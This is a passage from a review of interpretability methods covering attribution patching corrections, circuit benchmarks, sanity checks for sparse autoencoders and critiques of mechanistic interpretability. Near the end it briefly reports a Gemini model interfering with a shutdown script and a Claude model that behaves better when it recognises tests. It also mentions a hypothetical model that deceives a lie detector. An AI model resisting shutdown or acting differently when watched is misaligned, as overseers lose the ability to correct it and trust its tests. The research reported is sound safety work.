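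Because all the components change together along the shared path, a component's attribution can differ from the effect of patching it alone. If only one component moved at a time, completeness would make the integral equal to that effect. But this would take several backward passes per component, while patching the component measures the effect exactly in a single forward pass.

### Correcting the estimates

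Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the curvature of the whole network after the patched component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation with it, and a correction based on that function alone made the estimates worse. They add the second-order term of the Taylor series instead:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

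H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. Computing the new term takes one more backward pass and doesn't require writing out the full matrix. If the change in activation is large, the method can split it into K steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

For example, suppose m = 3a² − 2a³, which rises from 0 at a = 0 to 1 at a = 1 and has zero slope at both points. If a is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, patching changes m by −1.

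| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −3 |
| Second-order correction, two steps | −1.5 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −1.08 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | −0.99 |

Overshooting also happened in a real model. This table gives the average error for the five most important attention heads, as a percentage of the range of the exact effects:

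| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

The correction helped a great deal on some tasks and little on others, and errors in recalling facts stayed around 40%. By Zhang and Wang's count, the one-step version also needs two backward passes per head, while one forward pass would measure that head's effect exactly. Their score for flagging unreliable estimates contains the same second-order term, so it doesn't avoid this computation.

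Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the computation for exact patching instead. They found that on a single prompt the estimation errors for many neurons have the same sign. Their method measures a small sample of neurons, some with high estimates and some with low ones, and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. If the errors in the sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the correction is 0.03, whereas the mean would be 0.20 because of one outlier. The method uses its remaining measurements on the neurons with the highest estimates.

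With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the highest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since correcting by the median error of only the highest-ranked neurons made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors for the same component also tend to recur across prompts, so exact measurements on a few prompts can be used to correct estimates for later ones. These corrections reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% when models completed facts, but raised it by 52% on the IOI task with Qwen2.5-7B. Such corrections therefore need testing against new exact measurements before use.

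### Do the top components form a circuit?

Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a good circuit, because the circuit has to work when everything outside it is patched at once. Mueller and colleagues test this directly. They keep a method's top-ranked edges, replace all the other activations with those from a second prompt, and calculate what share of the model's preference for the right answer survives. They repeat this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure the average distance from a perfect share of 1:

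| Method (lower is better) | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark's models and tasks. Exact patching has no approximation error and did best on GPT-2 Small, but it did much worse on Qwen-2.5. This may be partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also patches each edge separately, so it can miss edges that compensate for each other.

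Learned masks avoid that problem by testing many components together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component a score that starts at 0 and train the scores as follows:

1. Draw a random number k, the size of the circuit for this step.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each activation mixed from its values on the two prompts according to its weight.
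4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

Because the circuit size k varies, the scores converge to a single ranking that must work at every size, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Setting the size directly instead of penalising it is similar to using fixed-area masks for photographs. Arora and colleagues proved that after one simple training step, the expected scores equal a weighted form of integrated gradients.

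Matryoshka Attribution reached first place on the MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the curve of surviving shares, so a circuit that matched the model at every size would get about 1. Scores far above 1 mean that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when they leave out components that work against it. The method is therefore very good at finding components that help, but its score is not evidence that it reproduces the model. Arora and colleagues noted that the score is unbounded and that large circuits dominate it. They added a measure that rewards small circuits for keeping the right answer ahead, and on that measure integrated gradients was close to their method and sometimes better.

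They also argue that the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't restrict their method, because it learns only an ordering and optimises a goal the user chooses. Still, the ordering is informative only about that goal and describes a whole set of prompts, not a single answer.

### Circuits of SAE features

Marks and colleagues used the same formulas with SAE features as the components. They also scored the SAE's error, the part of each activation that it fails to reconstruct. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so the team used integrated gradients with ten steps.

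About 100 components accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the teacher sees". A circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison overstates the advantage of SAE features, because the 100 components include error terms, each of which counts as one component but is a whole vector of numbers. Removing the error terms from the main stream of information between layers severely disrupted the model.

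David Udell tried a simpler gradient version on GPT-2 small and published the results on the forum LessWrong. The top-scoring feature matched the model's most likely next word for only two of five prompts, and the features feeding into it did not explain the choice. Udell concluded from this small test that SAEs trained separately at each point in the network were a poor basis for tracing a computation through it.

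Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a replacement model by swapping the original's blocks of neurons for a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate them. It then produces an attribution graph for each prompt. According to the PyPI page for an open-source version, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the graph contains the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on each later feature and output score. Holding the attention patterns and normalisation fixed makes these effects linear, so they can be calculated from the gradient without the error that affects attribution patching. It remains uncertain whether the replacement computes its answer the way the original does. Users can check parts of a graph by changing a feature and observing the output. Neuronpedia reports that researchers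 from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

### Is all attribution one problem?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that scoring inputs, training examples and components is largely the same task. Their comparison of methods, with EAP-IG added, includes these parallels:

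| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one and measure | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
| Average over all coalitions | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Fit a linear model to random removals | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn, which follows the training run | EAP-IG |

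They suggested that gaps in the comparison would point to new methods. In 2025 the comparison had no second-order method for components, and Zhang and Wang's correction has since filled that gap.

The parallel is less complete than it looks in the table. Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the three fields have different aims and that some methods, including those based on SAEs, don't fit their categories. Removing a training example also means training another model, whereas the other two kinds of attribution are computed on a fixed one.

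Unlike input features, components feed into one another. If one attention head passes its result to a second and the output depends only on the second, patching either head removes the whole effect, so their scores add up to twice the change in the output. A high score for a neuron is also harder to interpret than one for a word such as "teachers", because you can't tell from the score what the neuron does.

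## Which failures of saliency methods recur in newer interpretability research?

Much interpretability research now studies the internals of language models using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, circuits and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Some of these methods have failed in the same ways as saliency maps. Randomization tests in 2018 showed that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, and researchers have since found a similar problem with SAEs.

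### SAE features from random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. The language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, such as "legal terms". It then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Researchers have often taken a high score as evidence that the SAE found a concept the model under study had learned.

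Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a model with random weights but the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
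- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for a token each time the token occurred

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models.

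A random network still passes on information about its input. For example, the word "span" always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on that word, and the description "the word 'span'" predicts its activity perfectly. The control scored badly because it no longer gave each word the same vector every time.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained models, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

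SAE researchers made a similar point in a forum discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Leo Gao, who had worked on scaling SAEs to large models, blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse than those from trained ones. Another participant quoted Anthropic's first SAE paper, from 2023, which included a one-layer model with random weights. Many of that model's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. These replies defend SAEs well, but they also concede that the score is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

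One way to improve the evaluation is to retrain the SAE from a different random starting point, or seed, and check whether the same features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also got high interpretability scores, but their features did not reappear with other seeds.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that SAEs trained from different seeds need long training before they learn similar features. In a small transformer that did modular arithmetic, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At that stage, SAEs from different seeds were no more similar than random sets of directions. Their similarity kept rising for over 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the random level, and in Pythia-410M it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times that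 level. SAEs can therefore learn reproducible features, but they may not if training stops when the reconstruction looks good.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 features and used 20 at a time, so in principle they could have matched the data exactly.

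When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all of those were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

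For real activations, where nobody knows the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They froze one or the other at random values, or let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results for one SAE design were:

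| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature (chance is 0.5) | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues reported automatic interpretability scores of 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for trained sparse autoencoders. But the baselines came this close only under the loosest restriction on their training. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

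A decoder direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start can still change substantially. It can add a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to the start, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The second row of the table therefore describes a partly trained decoder. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 cuts the reachable similarity to about 0.3, and the scores for detecting concepts and editing facts then fell only to 0.637 and 0.681.

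Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons across two language models and three layers, at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20. Training helps, but less than people might expect from the way they use these scores.

The editing test gives credit to edits that do nothing, a flaw that also affected tests of heatmaps. The test swaps in features from "Tokyo" so that the model says Paris is in Japan, then checks that the model still says people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained version. When Casper and colleagues' trigger test measured average error, a blank heatmap beat most attribution methods.

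Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between them on each measure, with several seeds where possible.

### Several explanations for one network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

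Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this with current interpretability research. For example, a simple probe on the activations of an untrained BERT model predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. They argue that a missing correction matters less than non-identifiability, which means that the evidence researchers collect often fits several incompatible explanations.

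Suppose a network has two paths to the right answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing either path alone reproduces the network's answers, so a search could return either circuit, depending on its settings. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem describes the reverse case, in which different models receive the same explanation.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify three things: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation e then has the smallest average error:

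L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

In the example, both circuits correctly predict the intact network's output, but each gets one case wrong when tests also disable one path at a time. The first circuit, for instance, predicts that the network fails without the first path, although the second path still works. Only a circuit with both paths predicts every case correctly. If several explanations still fit equally well, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report that uncertainty, as clinical trials report confidence intervals.

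They also propose a simpler test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomized copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 4/21 (0.19) if three of them match the trained network. If none do, p is 1/21 (0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12, a standard correction for multiple tests, needs at least 239 random networks to reach the corrected threshold.

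Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe:

- **Film reviews:** Probes on every layer of a trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random copies.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of places:** The final layers of Pythia-160M beat copies that had random weights but kept the trained embeddings.

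The first result doesn't prove that BERT represents no sentiment. Random layers still carry information about which words a review contains, and a probe can infer a lot about sentiment from words such as "terrible". A trained model may carry more information about sentiment, but the difference may be too small to detect with 20 random copies.

Méloux and colleagues call the random-network test a very low bar, as the weight test is for saliency maps. Their experiments covered only probes, so their broader proposal still needs testing on circuits.

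### Comparisons with simple methods

Tests of saliency methods were often unconvincing until researchers added a simple baseline, such as an edge detector or a random ranking of pixels. Researchers studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made a similar correction in 2025.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that they had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. They had hoped classifiers built on SAE features would generalise well, but ordinary linear probes on the activations did better. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

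*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes did not consistently beat simple baselines. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

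SAEs are also used for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple methods steered better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that this was partly because of how the SAE features had been labelled. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B by matching each feature's activity to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but still did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. They kept only the best-matching features, so their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has a usable feature for every topic.

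In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of how networks work. It had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, without finding out whether this made them more useful. The team now starts from a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for a real goal, and tries simple methods first. For example, when a Gemini model interfered with a script that would shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

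The team still considers SAEs useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, saliency maps helped people confirm a suspected artefact but were unreliable for finding an unknown one.

Critics of this shift argued that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity, without a measurable goal set in advance. The team accepted that some researchers should keep working that way. A proxy task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

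The same checks work for the older and newer methods:

| Pitfall | Saliency-era case | Current case | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result survives randomization | Guided backpropagation drew nearly the same map for a random network | SAE features from random transformers scored close to those from trained ones | Apply the method to a random network |
| A useless answer scores well | A blank map had a lower average error than most methods at locating planted triggers | An SAE that explained no variance scored almost as well as a trained one at editing facts | Score an answer that is useless by design |
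| Several explanations fit | Very different attention weights led to the same prediction | Circuits through different paths reproduce the same answers | Repeat the search with other seeds, and add questions that separate the candidates |
| A simple method does as well | Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector at locating triggers | Linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting harmful prompts | Put equal effort into the simple method |
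| A slope stands in for an effect | The gradient is 0 for a saturated feature | Attribution patching can miss a saturated attention head | Make the change and measure the result |

### What does the saliency record imply?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) uses saliency maps as evidence against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its neurons and circuits. The essay lists saliency maps and SAEs among several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. It also describes a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another data set. In another example, a months-long study of the language model Chinchilla found a group of components that explained a task less well when the task's format changed slightly. The essay concludes that the returns have been close to zero and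 that the field deserves less money and attention.

When researchers randomized a network's layers, the saliency maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, but those from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did. The essay uses guided backpropagation to illustrate its claim that saliency maps barely changed in these tests, so its evidence is narrower than its conclusion. Some saliency methods did worse than others, so their record is a reason to test each method.

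Claims about a network's internals are also easier to test by intervention. If an SAE feature represents baseball, increasing its activity should make the model write about baseball, and Jørgensen and Hansen checked this kind of prediction. People can test a heatmap too, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, but many users of heatmaps never ran such a test.

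Intervening on a network doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that patching part of an activation can switch on a path the network doesn't normally use, and a 2025 proof that intervention-based methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed on random networks. Interventions therefore need the same random-network control as SAEs. In another 2023 study, disabling a component that had tested as important left the behaviour unchanged because other components compensated.

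Some interpretability tools have worked on measured tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that returns are close to zero. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This improved a safety test without a full account of how the model works. The result only partly supports SAEs, because they did no better than a simpler steering vector.

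The essay also argues that nobody can compress a model that takes up terabytes into a paragraph without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. This is a strong objection to a short explanation of a whole model. It is a weaker objection to an explanation of one behaviour, such as why Gemini interfered with its shutdown, when researchers can check that explanation on the cases they care about.

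*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects the debates over saliency maps and attention to current work on language models. The survey treats the search for complete understanding and the focus on practical tasks as separate research programmes, each with its own trade-offs. It also cites recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims.

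AI Frontiers prefers representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to alter a model's behaviour. This approach has similar problems. Probes can find seemingly meaningful patterns in random networks, and, according to Jørgensen and Hansen, *AxBench* reported weak results for every method that steers by adding a direction to the activations. Researchers who use representation engineering therefore also need to compare their results with those from random networks and from a well-written prompt.
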